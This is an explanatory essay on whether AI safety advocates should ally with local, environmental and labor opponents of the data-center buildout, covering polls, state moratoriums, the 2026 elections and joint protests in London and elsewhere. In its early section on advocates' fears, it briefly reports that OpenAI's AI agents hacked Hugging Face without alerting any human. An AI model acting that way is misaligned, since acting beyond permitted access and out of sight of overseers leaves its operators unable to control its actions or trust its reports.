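# Should AI Safety Advocates Ally with Local and Labor Opposition to the AI Buildout?

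## Who the safety advocates and the opponents of the buildout are

AI safety advocates are people and organizations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. There are few of them. A much larger and looser group opposes the AI buildout, which is the construction of data centers to train and run AI systems, along with the power supply and grid connections they need. These opponents include residents of the towns where developers want to build, environmental groups, some unions and many artists, and their reasons mostly have nothing to do with catastrophe. Both camps want the AI industry to slow down or accept limits. Since the data-center fights spread in 2025 and 2026, safety advocates, mostly in the United States, have argued over whether to ally with the buildout's opponents.

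The question tends to arrive as an email in which a coalition asks a safety organization with a dozen employees to sign a letter for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centers. The letter's reasons are water, electricity prices and pollution. The organization partly agrees with the demand but has no view on the water. Signing would put its name beside those of several hundred groups, some with members in every state, and under claims that nobody on its staff has checked. Legislators whom it hopes to persuade about something else would see its name there. Some advocates would sign and try to build a broad alliance. Others would keep their distance, and others would cooperate only on one shared demand.

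### What safety advocates fear and what they ask for

Safety advocates fear that companies will build AI systems more capable than people, fail to give them the intended goals, and then be unable to stop them. The worst outcome they fear is human extinction. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, names Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped launch modern AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, among the prominent holders of this view. Advocates could also point to events that summer. OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human, and on September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, a rival developer, accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives. The same guide describes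 a separate AI ethics camp, which is concerned with existing harms such as biased hiring tools, mass surveillance and the environmental cost of data centers. Some of its members regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Data-center opponents therefore already have allies among the critics of AI, and those allies are sometimes at odds with the safety advocates.

Safety advocates seek measures that govern the development of AI models more than the construction of data centers. The mildest would require outsiders to test and audit a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) for dangerous abilities before its developer may release it. A stronger measure would limit frontier development by capping the computing power that goes into a model or by pausing development outright. Many advocates also want an international agreement, because a developer in one country has little reason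 to stop while rivals elsewhere continue. Some advocates would count a good auditing law as a success, while others think that anything short of a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every domain, leaves the main danger in place.

The safety advocates have research, lobbying, protest and election groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, began by studying the mathematics of safe AI and now also argues for an international halt. Encode and ControlAI lobby legislators. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes volunteers to demonstrate for a pause. Public First, which two former members of Congress launched in late 2025, is an election committee that raises money to support candidates who favor safeguards on AI. It opposes Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC (a committee with no cap on what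 it may raise and spend). Much of the safety advocates' money comes from donors in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The letter in the email means different things to these organizations. A protest group needs demonstrators, and the buildout opponents have them. A lobbying group needs access to legislators in both parties, and a research institute relies almost entirely on its reputation for being careful.

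Training is the computation that creates a model, and inference is the computation that runs it for users. Frontier-model rules are laws on how companies develop, test and release the most capable models. For example, California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A moratorium, by contrast, regulates buildings. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) points out that the largest proposed facilities support both training and inference, so a town that blocks one usually cannot tell whether it has delayed a dangerous model or ordinary uses such as homework help. Preemption is a federal law or order that overrides state or local rules on AI. In principle it threatens both frontier-model rules and moratoriums, but how much it threatens each depends on the wording, since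 Congress could override state rules on models and leave zoning alone, or do the reverse.

### Who opposes the buildout, and why

The opposition has no single doctrine. In June 2026, Teirstein and Yoder reported in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that there were many distinct fights over recurring grievances: electricity bills, scarce water, noise, land, tax breaks, and distrust of technology companies and their owners. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Donald Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives object to a 40,000-acre project because of its tax breaks and the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Voters in Monterey Park, a left-leaning city in California, permanently banned data centers, citing air quality, drinking water, and public health.

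In Lysander, New York, near Syracuse, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting to oppose a proposed 300-megawatt data center, which would draw about as much power as a quarter of a million American homes use on average (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). In Tonawanda, in the west of the state, a developer wants to build another 300-megawatt facility on the site of a former coke plant. One resident there brought up Love Canal, the neighborhood where toxic waste was covered with clay in 1953 and people still live with the effects. People who live near old industrial land raise this objection to new industrial projects of many kinds, and it has little to do with AI itself.

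National organizations have joined the residents, mainly environmental groups such as Food & Water Watch, Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth. The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, is suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over alleged violations of the Clean Air Act at the Memphis data center where xAI trains its Grok chatbot. Other opponents object more to what AI does than to where data centers are built. Many unions fear for their members' jobs, although the building trades (the unions of electricians, laborers and other construction workers) get some of their work from data centers. Writers, illustrators and musicians object that companies trained models on copyrighted work without permission or payment. Many people also dislike the companies themselves. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that technology executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people".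 Some residents come to meetings because they fear AI itself, but that is well down the list of reasons.

### How large the opposition is

Opposition to local data centers is large, though its measured size varies between polls. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed on March 2–18, 2026, opposed a local data center for AI, including 48 percent who opposed it strongly, while barely a quarter were in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports only 49 percent opposed in a survey that also ended in March, and 61 percent in one that ran from mid-June to mid-July. The 22-point gap between two reputable pollsters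 in the same month suggests that the level depends a good deal on how pollsters ask the question. The rise within Annenberg's own series is better evidence, and it is steep for four months. By August, a survey for the energy publication Heatmap put opposition at 75 percent, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Only 8 percent of data center opponents live near a data center, according to an advisory firm's report described in Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). The term "local opposition" is therefore a little misleading. People oppose a data center that might be built near their home, often after hearing about an existing one elsewhere.

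Nearly everyone relies on one source for how opposition affects actual projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the same research, reports that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI firm, and describes its research as objective and nonpartisan. But it has some reason to count generously, because it sells the detailed version, with the list of projects, and offers subscribers updates on political risk to data centers.

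The larger difficulty is that the public summary gives one total for projects "blocked or delayed", and a delayed project may still be built. In June 2026 the Tonawanda application was on hold because the state's grid operator had a backlog, and the developer considered the delay temporary. It is unclear whether Data Center Watch would count such a case. The $130 billion is the value of the projects and does not measure how much money the opposition has cost anyone or how much computing power the industry has gone without.

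### From Maine's veto to the November elections

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers. The bill, LD 307, would have halted those above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, but said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project already under way at a former mill in the town of Jay. According to the Rockefeller Institute of Government, 14 states had considered moratoriums by June, and most of the bills had not advanced past introduction. Their thresholds ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin.

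New York went further. On June 4 its legislature passed a one-year halt, shortened from the original three years, for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower version, Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium to take effect. It stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more until another department completes a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. The order has no fixed deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) and most other accounts give the length as up to one year, but Foley & Lardner notes that this is Hochul's own estimate. The order pauses review only of incomplete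 applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), so a developer with a complete application could proceed.

WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that critics called the order a job killer. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York’s AI Data Center Moratorium*, the order's direct effect on the industry was probably small, because New York had not been among the busiest markets for the largest data centers. Developers worried more about which states would follow.

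The elections of November 3, 2026, made that worry more concrete. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The count for the whole year was 46 of 47, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). Some of these measures ban data centers, but National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) shows that many others are much narrower. Several apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts, or for a period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already hold approvals. The article adds that owners of existing data centers may profit, since they will face fewer new competitors and can charge higher rents.

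The races for governor may matter more. Candidates who had called for a pause won in Texas, Georgia, Maine and New Mexico. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, calculated that figure from a commercial database of projects. He warned against reading the results as the end of the boom, and expected pauses in some of the largest markets and new rules in many others. The pauses are not certain. Deb Haaland, the governor-elect of New Mexico, has promised an executive order on her first day in office, but a campaign call for a moratorium leaves open how long it will last and what it will exempt. Support for a halt is weaker in Congress. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, found that 16 percent of winners in settled races backed a ban or moratorium at some level of government,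 while 62 percent preferred regulation or conditions.

On December 1, 2026, before the newly elected members took their seats, the House gave final passage to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill shortens permitting for power plants, transmission lines and pipelines, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, calls it very much a data-center bill, because power is the industry's biggest bottleneck, and reports that Trump had pledged to sign it. Congress voted to speed up power projects for data centers while several states were preparing to stop the centers themselves. Most House Democrats opposed the bill, and their party takes control of both chambers in January.

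### A ladder of alliance

"Alliance" can mean very different arrangements. They can be ranked from loosest to closest: silence about the other camp's campaign, separate action toward the same vote, a joint letter, a joint bill, and a joint organization.

On November 18, 2026, a coalition of 115 groups, including the Sierra Club, asked the Trump administration to halt data centers on public lands. According to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*, their letter raises concerns about water, energy, wildlife, the rights of tribal nations, and whether the law permits data centers on that land. It does not discuss the dangers of AI models. The signers therefore don't have to defend forecasts about superintelligence, but they also get no help from people who believe those forecasts.

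*Separate action toward the same vote.* The permitting act is an example from the other side of the dispute. The renewable-energy and fossil-fuel industries both stood to gain from it, because wind and solar farms need new transmission lines and gas needs pipelines, and neither had to praise the other's product. The bill passed the Senate by 62 to 33, as WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports, and the House by 249 to 176. It did put the renewable companies at odds with most environmental groups, their usual allies, who opposed the bill.

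Sharing a stage falls between this rung and the next. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both spoke at a Washington conference called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders wanted an immediate pause on AI development and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and China cut off from American AI technology. According to Texas Public Radio, each got an audience without having to sign the other's proposal.

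On June 11, 2026, more than 500 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium in a joint letter, which Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers, 500+ Groups* (2026) quotes at length. They call data-center expansion one of the biggest environmental and social threats of the generation, blame it for fossil-fuel pollution and higher electricity prices, and mention AI's effects on jobs, social stability and economic concentration. None of the signers that the article names is an AI safety organization. A safety organization could have joined a very large coalition just by signing, but it would also have endorsed the letter's reasons, and the reasons quoted do not include the loss of control over AI.

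A joint bill requires its partners to agree on legally binding text, and each new partner wants changes. In July 2026 four Democratic legislators in New Mexico proposed a statewide moratorium, and colleagues told them that the idea was "dead on arrival". By December it had the support of the governor-elect and of Nathan Small, chair of the House appropriations committee and an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. That support brings many votes, but Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, thinks it may weaken the bill's substance. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) quotes her as saying that the people who brought Jupiter to the state were "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". Small says he is responding to constituents worried about water and power prices. That may well be true, but the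 proposal could still be diluted. A safety organization that wanted model testing in such a bill would run the same risk, because its partners could trade that clause away for a rule on electricity costs. The federal moratorium bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez raises the same question.

*A joint organization.* The organizers of the June letter announced the Stop Data Centers Coalition the same day, meant to support local fights and drive a national agenda. Unlike a letter, a coalition can pass on what one town learned to the next and return to Congress every session. But its members also become associated with positions it adopts after they join. Food & Water Watch, which organized the June letter and helped launch the coalition, had already joined nearly 120 groups in an April letter opposing faster approvals for data centers. According to Common Dreams' *Citing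 'Irreversible Harm,' 100+ Groups Urge Congress to Reject Rushed Data Center* (2026), the April letter defended the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act. A safety organization in the coalition could expect requests to help defend those laws too, and would have to explain each refusal to its partners.

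## The case for a broad alliance

Supporters of a broad alliance think that the obligations a coalition brings are a price worth paying. John Sherman, who runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to general audiences, wants safety advocates to run "full speed ahead" toward people who worry about their children or about data centers. He makes the point in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in a publication about AI policy that gives the fullest statement of the case ("normies" is slang for ordinary people). Put together from its supporters' arguments, the case runs as follows:

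1. Safety advocates are few, and politicians respond to what they think voters want.
2. The measures that safety advocates seek would cost a rich industry money, and the industry has organized to defeat even the mild ones.
3. Opponents of the buildout have members across the country, people who will turn up at a town meeting, and recent victories.
4. The two camps face the same companies and already share some demands, above all that the industry slow down.
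5. Time is short. If superintelligence may arrive within years, nobody can wait for a separate safety movement to grow large.
6. An alliance would therefore give safety advocates more power than it would cost them in clarity, reputation and effort.

### A few hundred people against a super PAC

In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with signs that mainly the protesters themselves would understand. One sign expressed hope that the companies' GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, would "chip and shatter". By then, Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million.

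Supporters of the alliance add that the AI industry has fought even moderate proposals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only very large or expensive models and required their developers to write safety protocols, undergo yearly outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Most of the leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some advocates concluded that the industry would resist any meaningful rule, so they might as well ask for a pause and build the movement that could win one. The gains that insiders made elsewhere have also proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded, and the European Union's AI Act, which the EU was preparing to weaken and delay.

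Both of these premises hold up fairly well, though SB 53 complicates them. It became law a year after the SB 1047 veto with no large protest movement behind it, but it is weaker and lacks the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. Lobbying can evidently win something without such a movement, but less than the lobbyists first asked for.

The number of safety advocates is growing too. Weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face hack and reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted in October 2026. That is a lot for PauseAI, which has groups in 17 countries, but still too few people to put pressure on a senator.

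### What the opponents of data centers could lend

Alex McCoy, who in April was head of left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that persuasion would never match the industry's money and influence unless safety advocates allied with "constituencies who can lend their power". Organizers on the left like to center campaigns on the people most affected, and McCoy gives the practical reason that those people will fight the hardest. For example, a parent has a reason to keep attending meetings if a data center is being built behind the school.

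Opponents of data centers are organizing across the United States and in Scotland. On July 18, 2026, Humans First held a national day of action aimed at 120 construction projects in 37 states, including one in Wasilla, Alaska, according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. In June, Seattle became the largest American city to halt data-center construction, and Spokane and Pierce County followed. Hundreds of people then demanded a statewide moratorium at 19 events around Washington State, according to Common Dreams' *Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs*. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that campaigns for green-belt land, told the Guardian that its list of supporters had grown from 400 to 4,000. In November, thousands of people marched to the Scottish Parliament, according to Yeni Şafak's *Thousands march in Edinburgh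 against large-scale AI data centers*.

Most of the American gatherings were small, however. The hundreds of people who turned out were spread over 19 events, or a few dozen at each, and the July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, drew dozens in heavy rain. The opponents win because a town board has only a handful of members, hears from a room full of its own voters, and has the legal power to refuse the permit. No comparable board decides whether OpenAI may train its next model. The opponents have clearly shown their strength in zoning fights, but whether any of it carries over to frontier-model rules has to be judged from voting records and polls. If it doesn't, an alliance would give safety advocates influence only over construction.

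### A shared opponent without a shared policy

Sherman asks listeners to imagine a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a developer is building a data center behind the neighborhood school. The teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and nobody knows what for. The older child talks about leaving college to work in construction. None of them worries much about superintelligence. Sherman, whose own main concern is extinction, regards their worries as "side roads" that lead there. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centers the symptoms, and unaccountable investors and executives the disease.

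Supporters of a broad alliance argue that it would be honest because the groups' complaints overlap. Workers who resent a company for changing their jobs without asking them already share part of the safety advocates' complaint, which is that the same company is risking their lives without asking them. Job loss also connects to what researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over work and decisions.

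An article in Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. The article treats this as a reason for safety advocates to join other people's coalitions, because extinction risk may never get onto the agenda on its own. But the same poll suggests that coalition partners would give up a clause on extinction risk before anything else.

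The usual reply to the case for an alliance is that people can oppose the same company without agreeing on a policy. Nova Scotia is a good example. Global News' *N.S. protests call for moratorium on data centre proposals in province* reports that nearly 1,000 people marched in Halifax against a data center that Everwind Fuels plans to lease to Anthropic for 20 years. Organizers counted seven rallies in the province that day, and nearly 28,000 people signed a petition. A safety advocate could comfortably have joined the march, since the data center would run Anthropic's assistant, Claude. But many of the marchers' complaints were about water, noise and power rates, and Everwind has already promised to pay for the electrical infrastructure and to cool the servers in a closed loop. If it kept those promises and most residents were satisfied, the protest would end and Anthropic would have its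 420 megawatts. A safety advocate would want to meet the marchers who stayed angry, including an organizer who objects to the push to put AI into everything.

A coalition's aims can shift considerably, as those of Humans First did. It began as an alliance of activists from the left and right and later became a conservative organization, according to Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* (2026). The group drove a bus more than 8,000 miles, finishing at the San Francisco offices of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and called for tighter rules on both AI development and construction. But its 13-point charter concentrates on citizens' rights, local control over where data centers go, and a ban on using them for unconstitutional surveillance. Kylie Jane Kremer, a senior adviser, said the group did not oppose AI itself and wanted the communities that host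 data centers to benefit from them. Safety advocates who had joined to seek a pause would have found themselves campaigning about data center siting instead.

People who favor broad movements concede part of this. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that the climate movement could hold together very different groups because they shared one goal, to slow and reverse global warming. She was unsure whether critics of AI could find an equivalent. PauseAI's American branch handles the problem by admitting people with any worry about AI, provided that they accept its proposed solution. That requirement makes its approach a good deal narrower than Sherman's "all of it".

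Some safety advocates raise a harder objection. They favor drastic measures, such as a treaty with China to pause frontier development, and argue that governments will consider these only if the people pressing for them understand why they are needed. Supporters who joined over concerns about water have no particular reason to hold out for a treaty. The two camps have a common opponent and both say "slow down", but they share a useful demand only if stopping construction lowers the risk that safety advocates fear.

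### A frontier-model clause in a county ban

One safety advocate proposed in 2026 to get around the mismatch by writing safety into the opponents' own legal texts. For example, an advocate might ask a county commissioner who is drafting a ban on data centers to add a line saying that AI companies may not supply untested models to the county. If she objected that this is a matter for the state, the advocate would tell her to leave it in and make the companies fight it, because the aim is to get people wondering what an untested model is. Sponsors of state ballot measures could add a similar clause, which would put the idea before every voter even if the measure lost. The advocate who proposed this did not think a moratorium was good policy in itself, but would tolerate parts of one in exchange for a say in it.

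The county's powers are strongest over land. It can refuse or pause permits, as Pierce County did, and set conditions on noise, water and power. It also decides what it buys, so it could probably refuse to use any AI model that an outside body hasn't tested for dangerous abilities. It might be able to make a developer disclose whether a site will train frontier models or only run finished ones, if it can link the disclosure to something it already regulates, such as electricity demand.

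Courts would probably strike down a county rule against supplying untested models to residents. Counties have only the powers that their states give them, and those seldom extend to a product that people use over the internet. In California, SB 53 explicitly bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Elsewhere, a company could argue that state or federal law overrides the rule, or that "untested" is too vague to enforce. The county has no laboratory, so its ordinance would have to specify who tests the models and what counts as a pass.

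Ballot measures are also vulnerable because many states allow an initiative to cover only one subject, and adding a rule on AI models to a measure on data centers invites a challenge on that ground. When a court strikes down one clause of an ordinary ordinance, it can often leave the rest in force, especially if the drafters included a severability clause. But a measure that breaks the single-subject rule may be removed from the ballot entirely, in which case residents would lose their proposed ban because of the added rule on models.

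The remaining benefit is publicity. The county would hold a hearing, the local paper would run a story, and a large AI company might sue a small county for trying to keep untested models out, which would make a fairly good headline for safety advocates. But in court, the company's lawyers would argue about jurisdiction and might never have to discuss testing, and the county would have to pay its own lawyers.

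The sponsors would also want something in return. Nearly all the local data-center measures passed in November 2026, so sponsors hardly needed help from people worried about superintelligence. Safety advocates could offer money or expert witnesses. Where an official already likes the idea, the clause is an easy way to start a conversation, and the purchasing rule might even last, but the clause would do almost nothing to regulate frontier models.

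### Marching together in London

Joseph Miller, who suspended his Oxford doctorate to run PauseAI's British branch, has tried such an alliance in a street protest. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2023), a thread of short posts he still adds to, he announced on February 4, 2026, what he believed would be the first protest by a coalition of different AI activist groups. He wrote that most people in AI safety like such protests in theory but have misgivings once they meet partners who don't emphasize extinction. He was enthusiastic about working with those partners but kept PauseAI UK's brand separate, with its own sign-up page and demands about slowing frontier development.

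The main partner was Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then decide how the country should develop and use AI. It also wants the government to carry out those decisions. This demand is about who decides, and an assembly might vote against a pause.

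On February 28 the two groups and several smaller ones marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind to Google's. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* (2026) estimates 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterward. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several demonstrations against data centers around Britain that weekend, supported the march. Many participants mentioned data centers and water.

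The official demand was about safety. Marchers called on Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to say publicly that they would support a global pause under a treaty. A bystander might have missed much of this. *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026), an account by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, estimates that half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's. A few speeches mentioned extinction, while others discussed monopoly power or threats to children, or condemned running data centers on nuclear energy. The marcher happily chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but stayed quiet for "Stop the slop!" and felt that the sensible part had been "overshadowed by the dumb".

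At the assembly, small groups discussed their fears and reported back. Extinction came first in the closing summary's long list. One group reported that the thing all its members could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

The marcher still thought well of PauseAI but probably would not attend another march that it organized jointly with a group the marcher disliked. This is one person's reaction, and the marcher admitted it was snarky, but it matters somewhat because PauseAI has recruited many of its supporters from people who think this way. Based on the sign-up lists, another participant guessed that Pull the Plug's people outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied to the marcher's account that attendance had gone up and the dilution had done little harm.

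The marcher had also said that press coverage might change the verdict. In November, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that more than 300 people at the February march had demanded that chief executives support a pause. The article included this written demand but did not mention monopolies or slop, which were topics of the speeches.

The November article covered a march that PauseAI UK organized itself. Hundreds of people came, and the protesters the newspaper quoted spoke of extinction and loss of control. Pull The Plug called its own March Against the Machines for December 5, and *Let People Control AI* invites anyone concerned about AI's effects to join. The group's announcement lists misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, but not extinction. The form in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lets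 people join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, and anyone marching because of superintelligence would have to tick "Other". The two groups also disagree about disrupting events, which PauseAI rejects.

PauseAI drew hundreds of people both in February, when it had a partner, and in November, when it didn't. The counts are too rough for a finer comparison, but a summer of alarming news may have raised attendance as much as the alliance did. The news also helped Pull the Plug. The Guardian report describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined the group because the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's warning had frightened her. Her case supports Sherman's argument, since fear of catastrophe led her to a group whose own announcement doesn't mention catastrophe.

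The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition puts the safety demand first, calling for an international treaty. According to a supporter, its members include an effective altruism chapter, a Democratic student club and two unions with about 1,000 members each. The coalition began only in 2026, and it is worth watching whether the unions turn out for a treaty.

### Public anger without an outlet

Supporters of the alliance also argue that staying away does harm. People are angry about AI whether or not safety advocates speak to them. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. It argues that lobbyists, populist politicians and lone extremists will use this anger if the people who have thought longest about the dangers only meet privately with officials.

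The article has little evidence for its suggestion that organized politics gives furious people an alternative to attacks like the one that April, when someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house. The man police arrested had already found PauseAI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in its online chat, so he did not lack a movement to join.

McCoy's version of the argument, which concerns legislation, is stronger. He says that Congress will eventually pass something on AI and that the organized groups that show up will shape it. Anton Leicht, a critic of popular movements for AI safety, expects that a broad coalition's more popular demands would push extinction risk out of the bill. McCoy could fairly answer that extinction risk is not in the bill now. But a safety organization can testify at a hearing without joining a coalition, so McCoy's argument supports taking part in politics more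 than it supports seeking allies.

The shortage of time is a reason both for and against a broad alliance. Miller takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, but twenty years passed between the founding of its main committee in 1787 and the law that ended the slave trade, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years can't wait that long and has good reason to work through an organization that already exists. But people who joined it over electricity bills may not come to care about model testing in the time that is left.

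The remaining claim is that the alliance's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, complains that people in the field won't act without concrete proof that something will work. He has a point, since nobody can prove the value of a large alliance before it exists.

Some drawbacks of an alliance are already visible. One supporter warns that blunt corrections of popular claims about data centers sound condescending and do AI safety more harm than good, but still wants advocates to correct misconceptions in a way that takes people's wider grievances against the companies seriously. An organization that depends on its reputation for accuracy would have to keep correcting its own partners, who may not welcome even tactful corrections. The harm would be greater if AI safety became one party's cause, or if the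 public held the organization responsible for what its allies did. But the benefits could be large if blocked data centers slow the training of frontier models, or if people who vote against a data center will also vote for rules on the AI that runs in it.

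## The case for keeping a distance

Some safety advocates would refuse to sign the coalition's letter even if they thought a moratorium would do some good. They expect a popular movement to lose interest in catastrophic risk, and they don't want their names under false claims about water. Many of them also believe they can achieve more by persuading the people who build AI and the officials who deal with them.

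### Why a movement might drift

In September 2025 Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged safety organizations and their donors to stay out of movement building. At the time, PauseAI's protests were attracting more notice, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Leicht was writing about a movement that safety organizations would build themselves, but he expected them to recruit people who already worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies, because he thought the argument about losing control of AI was too complicated to attract a crowd. An alliance with the buildout's opponents would draw on the same people.

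He starts from the premise that members of a movement commit themselves to a general idea and a few specific demands, and judge the movement by whether it wins those demands. If the leaders change the demands, members feel betrayed and start to split.

Safety advocates have to change their demands often because the usefulness of a policy depends on how good Chinese models are, how computing power is divided between training and inference, and which stage of training produces the dangerous abilities, all of which keep changing. Leicht thinks that a movement organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around a limit on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025.

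Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Its supporters disliked the EU for very different reasons, but they stayed united because they all wanted one thing, which never changed. After they won, nobody could easily lead them on to another cause. The UK Independence Party, which had pressed for the referendum, took nearly 13 percent of the vote in the 2015 general election and less than 2 percent in 2017. Leicht thinks safety advocates have no demand that large. Much of what they ask for, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, is too modest to rally anyone.

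Members also need to see that they are winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without appearing to change the subject. AI safety advocates have no similar way to show that the risk of extinction has fallen. Some apparent victories may even be harmful. If a company stopped releasing its most advanced models and used them only internally, protesters might celebrate, but outsiders would know less about what the models could do.

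A movement in this position, Leicht argues, takes up whatever its members find easier to pursue. Bias, pollution, inequality and dislike of large companies are all close at hand, and politicians can do more with them. A legislator who hears only that voters want AI regulated can also choose whichever regulation costs least. Safety advocates would have founded the movement, and people with other aims would be running it. (Leicht adds that critics would dismiss the whole thing as astroturfing and would blame moderate groups for the protesters' conduct. He prefers narrow organizations that each represent one constituency.)

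### Would a ban on superintelligence hold a movement together?

Leicht's point about changing demands is weakest against advocates who want a ban on superintelligence. Their demand is at least as large as leaving the EU, and it doesn't depend on which chips or training methods companies use. A law would still need a measurable limit, revised as methods improved, but the movement's members could leave that to specialists. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, and the European Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

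The years after the Brexit vote are less encouraging. Leave voters had agreed on leaving but not on the terms, and Parliament fought over those for more than three years. "Stop superintelligence" leaves at least as many terms unsettled. In a later essay, *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht predicted that a popular pause would probably apply only in the United States. It would lack both the export controls (limits on selling advanced chips abroad) and the limits on companies' internal use of models that safety advocates would want. In a reply, *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a supporter of an international pause expected national-security officials to oppose a US-only pause, which would push the president to veto it or negotiate a wider one. Leicht answered that this relied on a very specific forecast of how officials would behave. People who are simply angry about AI could be satisfied without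 an international agreement, which would take far longer to arrange than a domestic pause.

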